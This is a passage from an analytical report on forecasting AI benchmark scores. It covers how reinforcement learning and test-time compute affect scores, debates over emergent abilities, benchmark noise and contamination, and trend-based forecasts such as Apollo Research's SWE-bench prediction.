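When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had increased both training compute and "inference-time reasoning" by another order of magnitude. The higher scores therefore reflect both increases. OpenAI also reported that o3 did better than o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and response time, so the gains did not come only from longer reasoning.

Ord estimates the size of the training effect from OpenAI's charts of accuracy against tokens. The released o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy about as much as a threefold increase in test-time compute. This fits the o1 charts, where the training slope was about half the test-time slope.

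When scores are in the middle of a benchmark's range, these slopes imply ten times the training compute would add about 15 points and ten times the test-time compute about 30. By that estimate, training accounted for roughly a third of the combined effect. The split can't apply directly to AIME, where o1 had only about 25 points left to gain, and it assumes the two effects add up.

Answers tend to lengthen during training. OpenAI did not say whether it held answer length constant in the training chart, so some of the apparent training effect may come from extra test-time compute.

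The same question arises for the earlier change from ordinary models to reasoning models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier Sonnet that Ord assumed was its starting point. The reasoning model scored 49 points higher on a mock version of AIME, 34 points higher on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. After Ord adjusted for the number of tokens, these gains fell to 4, 6, and 9 points. Longer reasoning therefore accounted for between 63% and 92% of the gain, depending on the benchmark.

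Two researchers at Epoch AI had previously put the split at about half and half. They measured the training effect using the reasoning model with its thinking mode switched off. Even then, the model wrote chains of reasoning about twice as long as the older model's, so Ord's adjustment is probably better. Training mattered under either split, because the older model had not learned to use reasoning 30 times as long and would probably not have made the same gains with more tokens. A forecaster therefore also has to allow for a change in the next model's token budget.

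### How long compute could grow tenfold

An outsider in 2024 would also have needed to predict how much compute OpenAI would use. Compute grew unusually fast because reinforcement learning had started from a small base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written in 2025, examined how long that growth could continue.

The analysis interprets OpenAI's tenfold increase as referring to reinforcement learning compute rather than total training compute. The o3 chart supports this, since the earliest model on it scored about 25% on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that fraction referred to total training compute, the model would hardly be able to attempt the problems.

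OpenAI has not disclosed the absolute amounts of compute, so Epoch AI looked at other models. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations, or 20% of the compute for pretraining. That estimate is uncertain, and Khatri and colleagues put the share for R1-Zero below 4%. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used around 10^23 operations and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning less than 10^20, but both had already learned from the written reasoning of other models, so their low figures are weak evidence of how much compute o1 or o3 needed.

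The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 operations in total, about 170 times the estimate for R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, while the largest runs grew fourfold a year, it would match them in roughly 8 to 15 months. After that, developers could increase it only as fast as their total compute. Epoch AI expected this to happen perhaps within a year, and warned that progress in reasoning models might slow as a result.

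Growth of tenfold every four months is a thousandfold increase in a year. At 15 points per tenfold, that would add 45 points to a benchmark score in the middle of its range, while fourfold growth in a year would add only 9. These figures assume a fixed recipe and a constant slope, so they illustrate how much a forecast depends on the growth rate, not what any particular model should have scored.

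xAI may have reached the limit quickly. According to Ord, a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4 suggested that the model's reinforcement learning compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. Other companies' figures are not public, so the more general forecast is hard to check.

Epoch AI also listed ways its conclusion about progress could be wrong. Progress could slow sooner if developers ran out of suitable problems, or if the training did not carry over to subjects where answers are hard to check. Better data and algorithms could instead keep scores rising after compute growth slowed. Later results look closer to this last possibility. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main tiers of FrontierMath fourteen months after Epoch AI measured about 10% for o3, although corrections to the benchmark explain some of the rise.

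### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

Ord goes further and argues that multiplying reinforcement learning compute improves scores only a little. On the o1 charts, a 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from 20% to 80%. The slope for reinforcement learning compute is half as steep, so the same gain takes a 10,000-fold increase.

Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to the total while the starting amounts were tiny. In Ord's example, the increase from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten.

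Ord then compares this with the jumps between generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies estimated that a 1,000-fold increase in test-time compute would give a similar improvement. Achieving it through reinforcement learning would take twice as many orders of magnitude, a million-fold increase that no company could afford. The original October 2025 version of Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* predicted that cheap scaling would end after one more tenfold increase. The November version allowed for a further factor of 10 or 100.

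Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the benefit but disputes how much can be concluded about the returns to training. The slopes come from a few points on OpenAI's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still a small part of the budget, so later recipes may do better. The reply cites experiments in which an improved recipe gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute, though these experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3.

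Ord's conclusions depend heavily on the slope because they are powers of ten. If a better recipe doubled the slope, the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100, and the factor of one million to 1,000. The exchange rate between o1 and o3 is fairly well supported, since the training curves and the token comparison agree. The million-fold estimate is much weaker because it chains three rough conversions and assumes that one company's early recipe is typical of later ones.

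Ord's check against GPT-5 shows the problem with applying the rate to later models. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to match its scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This would fit the pattern if OpenAI had used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute, but the company has not disclosed whether it did.

In its reply, Epoch AI also argues that high test-time costs don't last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's small model o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but the total price still fell to about a third. At Ord's exchange rate, reinforcement learning compute would have had to grow more than 70-fold in eight months to cut token use this much on its own. Other improvements probably contributed, including differences between the two underlying models.

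Later scores show that poor returns from one input were a bad basis for predicting a slowdown on benchmarks. They don't refute Ord's estimate of the returns to compute, since developers changed much else at the same time. The essay's premise that pretraining had stalled now looks doubtful, because OpenAI listed pretraining among the sources of GPT-6 Astra's gains.

### What outsiders could have predicted

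The direction of the change was predictable. The o1 charts gave good reason to expect that more reinforcement learning and test-time compute would raise the AIME score, and o3 did score higher. Even so, Interconnects called o3 "far more unexpected than o1", and ARC Prize wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. Some of that surprise came from o3 following o1 by only three months, and some from its results on benchmarks for which OpenAI had published no curve.

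Someone with OpenAI's internal numbers could probably have predicted the size of the AIME gain to within several points. An outsider would have had to guess the increase in compute. Extending the straight line would have given a pass rate of about 82% for a threefold increase and about 91% for a tenfold increase.

Ord found no public training curves from OpenAI for benchmarks other than AIME, so forecasters had no similar trend to extend for SWE-bench Verified or FrontierMath. They could have applied the AIME rates to FrontierMath, multiplying o1's odds of solving a problem by two for the extra training and by four for the extra test-time compute. Starting from 2%, this gives about 14%, which is between o3's scores of 10% and 25%. But there was no reason to expect FrontierMath scores to improve at the same rate as AIME scores, and a score under 2% on 180 problems means at most three were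 solved, which is too few to support any forecast.

FrontierMath's problems are also mostly private. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that the public therefore can't tell whether a higher score reflects much better reasoning or unexpectedly simple problems. OpenAI was in a better position to tell because, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it had access to all but 50 of the 300 questions it had commissioned, along with their solutions.

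It is also unclear how closely o3 followed o1's recipe. The simplest explanation, according to Interconnects, was that o3 used the same method at larger scale, possibly with a starting model two to five times bigger. The released o3 had also learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. An outsider in September 2024 knew none of these choices and would have had to guess the starting model, the training compute, and the number of attempts per problem to forecast the December scores.

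## How steady improvement can look like a jump on a benchmark

To predict o3's benchmark scores, even someone who knew every detail of its training would have needed to work out how improvement in the model translates into points. That depends on how the test awards marks, how many questions it has, how hard they are and whether they contain mistakes. Models can improve steadily while their scores stay near zero for several generations and then climb quickly. They can also keep improving while their scores barely move because the test has become too easy.

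### Twenty steps and one final answer

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, any wrong step makes the final answer wrong, and a program checks only that answer. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it solves the problem with probability p^20. The model solves about 12% of such problems when p is 0.90, 36% when p is 0.95, and 82% when p is 0.99.

The following table supposes that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

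| Errors per step | Score with credit for each step | Score on final answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 12% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 98.8% | 78% |

Giving credit for each step would show fast progress that gradually slows, while marking only final answers would show almost no success from the first two models and then two gains of about 24 points each. On a test of 30 such problems, the first two models would most likely both score zero, so a forecaster would have no trend to extend.

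The forecaster could instead predict the reliability per step and raise it to the 20th power, but this magnifies any error. If the forecast is 0.95 and the true value is within 0.02 of that, the final score could be from 23% to 54%.

Real errors are not independent either. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total by adding one word's number per turn. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the trials. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and larger models were just as susceptible. The planted errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

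A reasoning model can also notice a mistake and go back to fix it. If a model gets 90% of steps right on the first try and repairs half of its errors, it ends up with 95% of steps right, and its score on the 20-step problems rises from 12% to 36%. A recipe that teaches a model to check its work could therefore produce a large jump in its score without making its first attempt at any step more accurate.

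Recent models still struggle with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can build working 3D worlds in code. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was smallest when the model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, so the harness also affects how quickly errors accumulate.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

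Researchers were arguing about such jumps before reasoning models existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller models lack it. In one of its dozens of examples, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement, which is why emergence matters for forecasts of a scaled-up recipe.

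Wei and colleagues already knew that scoring only the final answer could hide gradual progress. They thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to get a long answer right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, put much more weight on how answers are scored. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same outputs in two ways. Ability seemed to appear suddenly under exact match, which requires every digit to be right, but rose smoothly when they counted how many symbols would have to change to correct the answer. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models were above chance under exact match, which earlier tests had been too small to detect.

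They then examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these claims relied on either exact match or a multiple-choice score. Multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, because a model gets credit only when it gives the correct option the highest probability. If it gives the correct option 10% and a wrong one 35%, it scores zero, and raising the correct option to 30% doesn't change that. This partly answers the point about classification tasks.

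Wei replied that the pass mark is often what people care about. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23, where the answer should be 38 and partial credit for 37 would be of little use. A smoother measure would be very useful if it could predict when a model will pass, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that one could. In Quanta Magazine (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li similarly objected that the "mirage" paper did not explain how to predict which measures would jump, or when.

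The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that many jumps come from smooth underlying progress. But that helps a forecaster only if there is a reliable way to predict the final score from the smooth measure. OpenAI had done this for GPT-4's coding score, but only after excluding the hardest problems.

Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols among the tasks that still show sharp changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes one of the smooth measures, the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Lower scores are better. On a balanced four-option test, a model that always puts 100%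 probability on option A averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. The paper concludes, in a passage quoted by *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that emergent abilities appear when pretraining loss falls past a "tipping point", even under continuous measures.

### The same recipe with different results

Chance during training is another possible explanation for jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs mostly succeeding and others mostly failing.

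As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see either a smooth rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds. The runs still formed separate clusters of failures and successes when scored with a continuous measure of error instead of exact match, so exact-match scoring did not cause the clusters.

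The group found something similar with an ordinary language model. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B in 80 random ways and retrained each version on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 10% MMLU data, one cluster of models scored near zero because they had not relearned the answer format, while the others scored 25% or more. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B relearned the format every time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that chance also affects when abilities appear during a training run. In models with 14 to 410 million parameters, abilities appeared abruptly when the model learned certain patterns of attention to earlier words.

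A forecast for a scaled-up recipe may therefore need to include both the chance that the run acquires a skill and the likely score if it does. This evidence comes from small models, and none of it involves reinforcement learning for reasoning. The three repeat runs in the Meta study had nearly the same ceilings, but an average over 1,000 mathematics problems could hide large differences on individual skills.

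### How the mix of questions shapes the curve

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and the average can rise gradually even if the model masters each question quite suddenly. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives a simple way to calculate this. The chance that a model solves a question is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, controls how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If a is low, the curve is flat. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that even some strong models fail such questions.

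In two invented benchmarks, every question has a = 2. All questions on the first have a difficulty of 0, while the difficulties on the second are spread evenly from −4 to 4.

| Ability θ | Score with equal difficulties | Score with spread-out difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 13% |
| −2 | 2% | 25% |
| −1 | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 87% |

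On the first benchmark, most of the gain comes between ability levels of −1 and 1. Scores on the second rise by about 12 points per unit of ability throughout. A forecaster who tested models at −3 and −2 and drew a straight line through their scores would predict later results quite accurately on the second benchmark, but would badly underestimate the third and fourth models on the first.

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimated abilities for 6,612 saved versions of language models and found that ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. If ability also rose this way in a reinforcement learning run, so that θ = k·log C + c, a benchmark of equally hard questions would produce the curve

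P = 1 / (1 + (Cmid/C)^(ak))

This is the sigmoid from the Meta study with a starting pass rate of 0, a ceiling of 1 and B equal to ak. The steepness B would then depend on both the training, through k, and the test, through a. This might partly explain why the Meta group's joint run had a B of 2.05 in mathematics and 1.09 in code. In this model the score always approaches 100%, so a ceiling below 100% means either that ability levels off or that some questions don't fit the formula.

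In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply nearly the same formula to whole benchmarks to build a composite capability index. The slope for each benchmark reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. They warn that the formula probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat, early part of the curve. FrontierMath's Tier 4 was among the hardest on their list in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on it six months later.

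### Noise, mistakes and leaked questions

If a test samples n questions from a much larger pool and the model's score is s, the standard error from the choice of questions is about

√(s(1 − s)/n)

At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 30 questions, the number in a year's AIME papers, and about 2 points with 500, the number in SWE-bench Verified. A model could therefore easily score 9 points higher or lower on one year's AIME than it would on a larger set of similar problems, while SWE-bench Verified has much less of this noise.

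Repeating the test doesn't remove this error. Extra attempts give a better estimate of how often the model solves these 30 questions, but other questions might have been easier or harder for it. If its success rates on individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the standard error would still be about 5 points after unlimited attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' mixed run, the same model scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME papers and 31.4% on the 2025 papers. The choice of questions could plausibly explain much of that gap. This error matters less for forecasting scores on a fixed set of questions, or comparing two models on that set, than for forecasting scores on next year's papers.

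Small tests are especially bad at detecting early progress. A model that solves 1% of problems has a 74% chance of scoring zero on 30 questions with one attempt at each. On 500 questions, that chance is below 1%.

Mistakes in the test also limit scores. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, even a perfect model will score only about 95%, and a forecaster could mistake this ceiling for the limit of the training recipe. Correcting the test then makes scores jump with no change in the model, as happened when Epoch AI revised FrontierMath.

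Leaked questions raise the scores of weak models most. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) noted that training data from the internet may include the test itself, and that outsiders who can't see the data can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. Suppose models have memorised 10% of a test and the answer key is wrong on another 5%. A model that can solve 20% of the remaining questions scores 27%, and one that can solve 90% scores about 87%, so a real improvement of 70 points shows up as about 60.

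Leaks also distort trends over time, since an old test has had more time to get into a newer model's training data. Training on tasks similar to the test can have a comparable effect without any leak. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this kind of training can make scores look more predictable while confounding comparisons between older and newer models.

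Ho and colleagues point out that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. On the invented benchmark with equal difficulties, raising ability from 2 to 3 adds less than 2 points, while the same improvement in the middle of the range added 38. Progress can therefore seem to stop just as it becomes more useful. By the formula in Sinha and colleagues' paper, raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to about 690, but a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one point.

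### Predicting from more than the final score

Attempts to predict benchmark scores from pretraining loss have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores went up and down, jumped, showed no clear trend, or fell as models improved.

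Small changes in the set-up could alter the result. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another that used a different number of answer choices. Measuring loss on different text could even reverse which of two training datasets looked better. A forecaster therefore has to hold the test procedure fixed as well as the recipe. More encouragingly, *Small-Scale Experiments* cites another 2025 study that found loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size and design as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

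Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast a held-out model's accuracy on CORE, a composite of 22 tasks. It predicted the loss on the correct answers for each of 17 tasks, converted each loss into an accuracy and scaled up the average. The forecast was 0.3837, and the model scored 0.3865.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, May 2026) used worked solutions to get more information from weak models. The model reads an expert's solution instead of writing its own, and the researchers record what it would have predicted at each token. From these predictions they built 80 measures, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on rare tokens or on places where the model was uncertain. A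 model that never reaches the right answer may still get better at predicting the solution's tokens, so these measures can improve while its score remains at zero.

The group tested forecasts on the pretraining run of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, using the first 80,000 steps to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps, nearly 18 times the compute. The new method's average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute alone. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the forecast from compute was almost exactly right.

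That forecast extended a single run, and the ten benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, not hard reasoning problems. For reasoning, the group showed only that the measures follow smooth curves and rank models well. Across 18 reasoning models and six benchmarks that included AIME, the measures had a rank correlation of 0.81 with actual performance, compared with 0.36 for general loss. The method has not been tested on forecasting an AIME score over a similar distance.

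*Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to answering Wei's challenge. It made benchmarks easier by showing models varying portions of a worked solution. With half of the solution's words visible, even quite small models scored above 7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without hints, models trained with up to 1,000 times as much compute stayed near zero.

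The group found that more hints and more compute had similar effects on the score, and fitted both together. In simplified form, their law is

score = σ(β1·C + β2·H + β3)

where C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test. The full version also has adjustable upper and lower limits.

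In their most detailed test, they used models trained with at most 10^20 floating-point operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. That model solved 25.9% of the problems. The forecast was within 3 points, while an ordinary sigmoid fitted without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including AIME, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

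These results are impressive for a 1,000-fold scale-up of a recipe, but they depended on favourable conditions. The best forecast used a stronger model that had seen the solutions and could steer the weaker ones token by token. Training several copies from different random seeds was also important. With only one copy at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggest it would. Only one of the five model families was a controlled series trained with one recipe, and it covered pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

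Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. The group assembled seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems and needed 4,096 attempts per problem to establish their true order. One attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as well as five attempts without hints.

### Surges or a rising tide

Researchers at MIT FutureTech have asked whether AI abilities across many kinds of work arrive in surges or rise together. In their April 2026 announcement, *New MIT research overturns prior view*, they contrast their finding with evidence that models can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. That evidence comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

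*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 ratings of answers from 41 language models. The answers covered more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task would take a person and rated the answer from 1 to 9. A rating of at least 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits, and 60% of the answers met that standard.

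The researchers then estimated how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Their formula resembles the item response model, with the logarithm of a task's duration in place of its difficulty. In their data, the log-odds of success were 0.27 lower for a task ten times as long, so a success rate of 60% would fall to about 53%. When they fitted the formula to METR's data, the drop was 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%. With the steeper drop, an improving model quickly goes from failure to success on tasks of a particular length, whereas with the smaller drop it improves gradually on short and long tasks alike.

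Progress was still fast. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% to over 70%. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but this figure exaggerates their progress. Doubling a task's length lowered the success rate by only about 2 points, so a model needed to gain only about 2 points to handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

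They considered several explanations for the disagreement. METR's data include tasks that take seconds, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in workers' time estimates could flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think the kind of task probably matters more, since METR used research and software tasks with fairly definite right answers, while office work often has many acceptable ones.

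The MIT study may also have left out tasks where failures accumulate. Every task had to fit into a single prompt, and the researchers asked for answers of at most 700 words. The models did not have to work with files or software over many turns. The data also end in 2025, before the current generation of models.

Reasoning benchmarks are scored more like METR's tasks, because a program accepts only one exact answer or a patch that passes every test. The subject seems to matter less than the scoring, since computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of −0.29 in the MIT data, almost the same as the overall figure. Gradual improvement in people's ratings of office work is therefore weak evidence that scores on FrontierMath or AIME will also rise gradually.

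## Trends across model generations and what happens when the recipe changes

The MIT study estimated the pace of progress from 41 models without modelling how developers had trained them. Forecasts of the best score at a future date usually leave out training methods too. The release date is often the only input, and the forecaster assumes that whatever has driven progress so far will continue at the same rate.

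### Extending a line by date

The simplest version takes a few minutes. The forecaster lists the models that set a record when they came out, plots their scores against their release dates and fits a straight line:

y = a + b·t

Here y is the score, t is the time in years and b is the points gained per year. Extending the line gives a forecast for any later date.

A single benchmark rarely supports a trend line for long, because scores stay near zero, climb quickly and then saturate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale with the item response approach of Ho and colleagues. Results from models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two, so the index can compare old and new models even if they share few benchmarks. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Each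 score is an estimate, and Epoch AI has revised its method to get better-justified margins of error, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

The line has no term for compute, algorithms or data. To see what this leaves out, suppose that the index follows a log-linear law and gains β points for each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows by g factors of ten per year, the slope of the line by date is

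b = β·g

With β = 10 and g = 0.6 (compute growing about fourfold a year), the index rises by 6 points a year. It would rise by 12 points a year if a new recipe gained twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute, or if developers kept the old recipe and increased compute sixteenfold every year. The two charts would look identical, but the second trend would soon end because no developer could afford sixteenfold growth for long.

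A trend by date can therefore stay accurate for years without anyone knowing exactly why, and it doesn't show when one of its causes is about to change.

### Eight curves tested on later models

The arrival of reasoning models was a change of this kind. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a trend break in four measures of progress. The first two were the capabilities index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a mock AIME. The fourth used WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing code for unusual machine learning problems.

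The group fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single breakpoint | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Accelerates very slowly |
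| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Accelerates steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Accelerates |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Accelerates ever faster |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at time t0 |

A curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the earliest models and measured the error on models released later. Then it added the next model to the fit and repeated the test, through the end of the data. The main comparison used the average error over the six months after the last model in each fit.

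Separating reasoning models from other models performed best overall on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The conclusion held when Epoch AI changed which releases it counted and when it adjusted for developers now releasing models more often.

The test was less decisive about the shape of the new trend. On each measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. These curves give similar forecasts over six months but diverge over several years, since one continues in a straight line and another becomes infinite. The sigmoid and the log-linear law also give similar forecasts at short range and different ones at long range.

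The reasoning split also depends on hindsight, because nobody could have fitted a line to the scores of reasoning models before o1 appeared. A forecaster using the straight line would have been too low as soon as the jump happened, and the error would have grown because the new line was steeper. The study is good evidence that the trend broke and that forecasters should have switched lines once they saw the break, but it gives no method for predicting the next one.

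WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. On this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to detect a break.

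### Why the cause is uncertain

Within the few months around the break, developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out their reasoning, and test-time compute increased. Epoch AI treats the split between reasoning and other models as a convenient label for all of these changes. Nearly every model after the break has all three, so we can't tell from release dates how much of the break is due to reinforcement learning.

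Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet and attributed most of the gain to longer reasoning. The comparison covers only one pair of models and does not explain why later reasoning models improved at a faster rate. The faster improvement could come from better recipes, faster growth in compute or stronger starting models.

The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, areas that developers have deliberately tried to improve and where programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may be smaller where answers are harder to verify. AIME and SWE-bench Verified are the kinds of test on which progress sped up, so extending the old trend would probably underestimate progress on them.

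### A forecast for SWE-bench Verified

In February 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which used information available to outsiders to predict how well the best software agents would do on benchmarks. It contains one of the few forecasts by date that we can now compare with an outcome.

Its methods built on observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. A researcher collects the benchmark scores of existing models, instead of training a new series, and looks for a common factor behind the scores. A single number per model, the first principal component, explains about 80% of the variation in scores across benchmarks. The researcher can then study how this number grows and how scores on each benchmark depend on it.

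Apollo compared six methods. Two predicted the benchmark score directly, from either the release date or the pretraining compute, using a sigmoid. The other four went through an intermediate measure of general ability, which was either the principal component or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. With the release date as input and Elo as the intermediate measure, the method has two steps:

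Elo = a + b·(release date)

benchmark score = sigmoid function of Elo

The intermediate step let the forecaster estimate the trend in ability from more models, because only a few leading models had scores on the newest agent benchmarks but many more had Elo ratings.

Apollo tested the six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard, again predicting later results from earlier ones. It then chose the method above, partly because that method had performed competitively and partly because release dates and Elo ratings were easy to find, whereas developers often don't disclose training compute.

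Apollo predicted that in January 2026 agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. Elicitation means improving the prompts, tools and surrounding software to get the most out of a model. Anthropic reported the highest score of 2025, 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. The 54% forecast is harder to check because developers usually report results from a setup they have optimised.

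An error of 6 points after almost a year is good, particularly during a change in how developers trained their models. The forecast was too high, whereas Apollo expected it to be too low. Nearly all the models behind it predated the shift to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and some members of the team thought the figures too conservative. One possible explanation is that the high-elicitation data already included an agent built on o1. Another is that the forecast used a sigmoid that rises smoothly to 100%, while the last unsolved problems on a benchmark can be unusually hard or contain mistakes.

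Apollo also predicted when scores would reach certain levels, but its intervals were so wide that the central dates alone are not very informative. Its central date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The best score passed 90% at some point between January and September 2026, within that almost two-year interval. For RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, Apollo's central date for matching human experts was December 2026, and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

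### The time horizon

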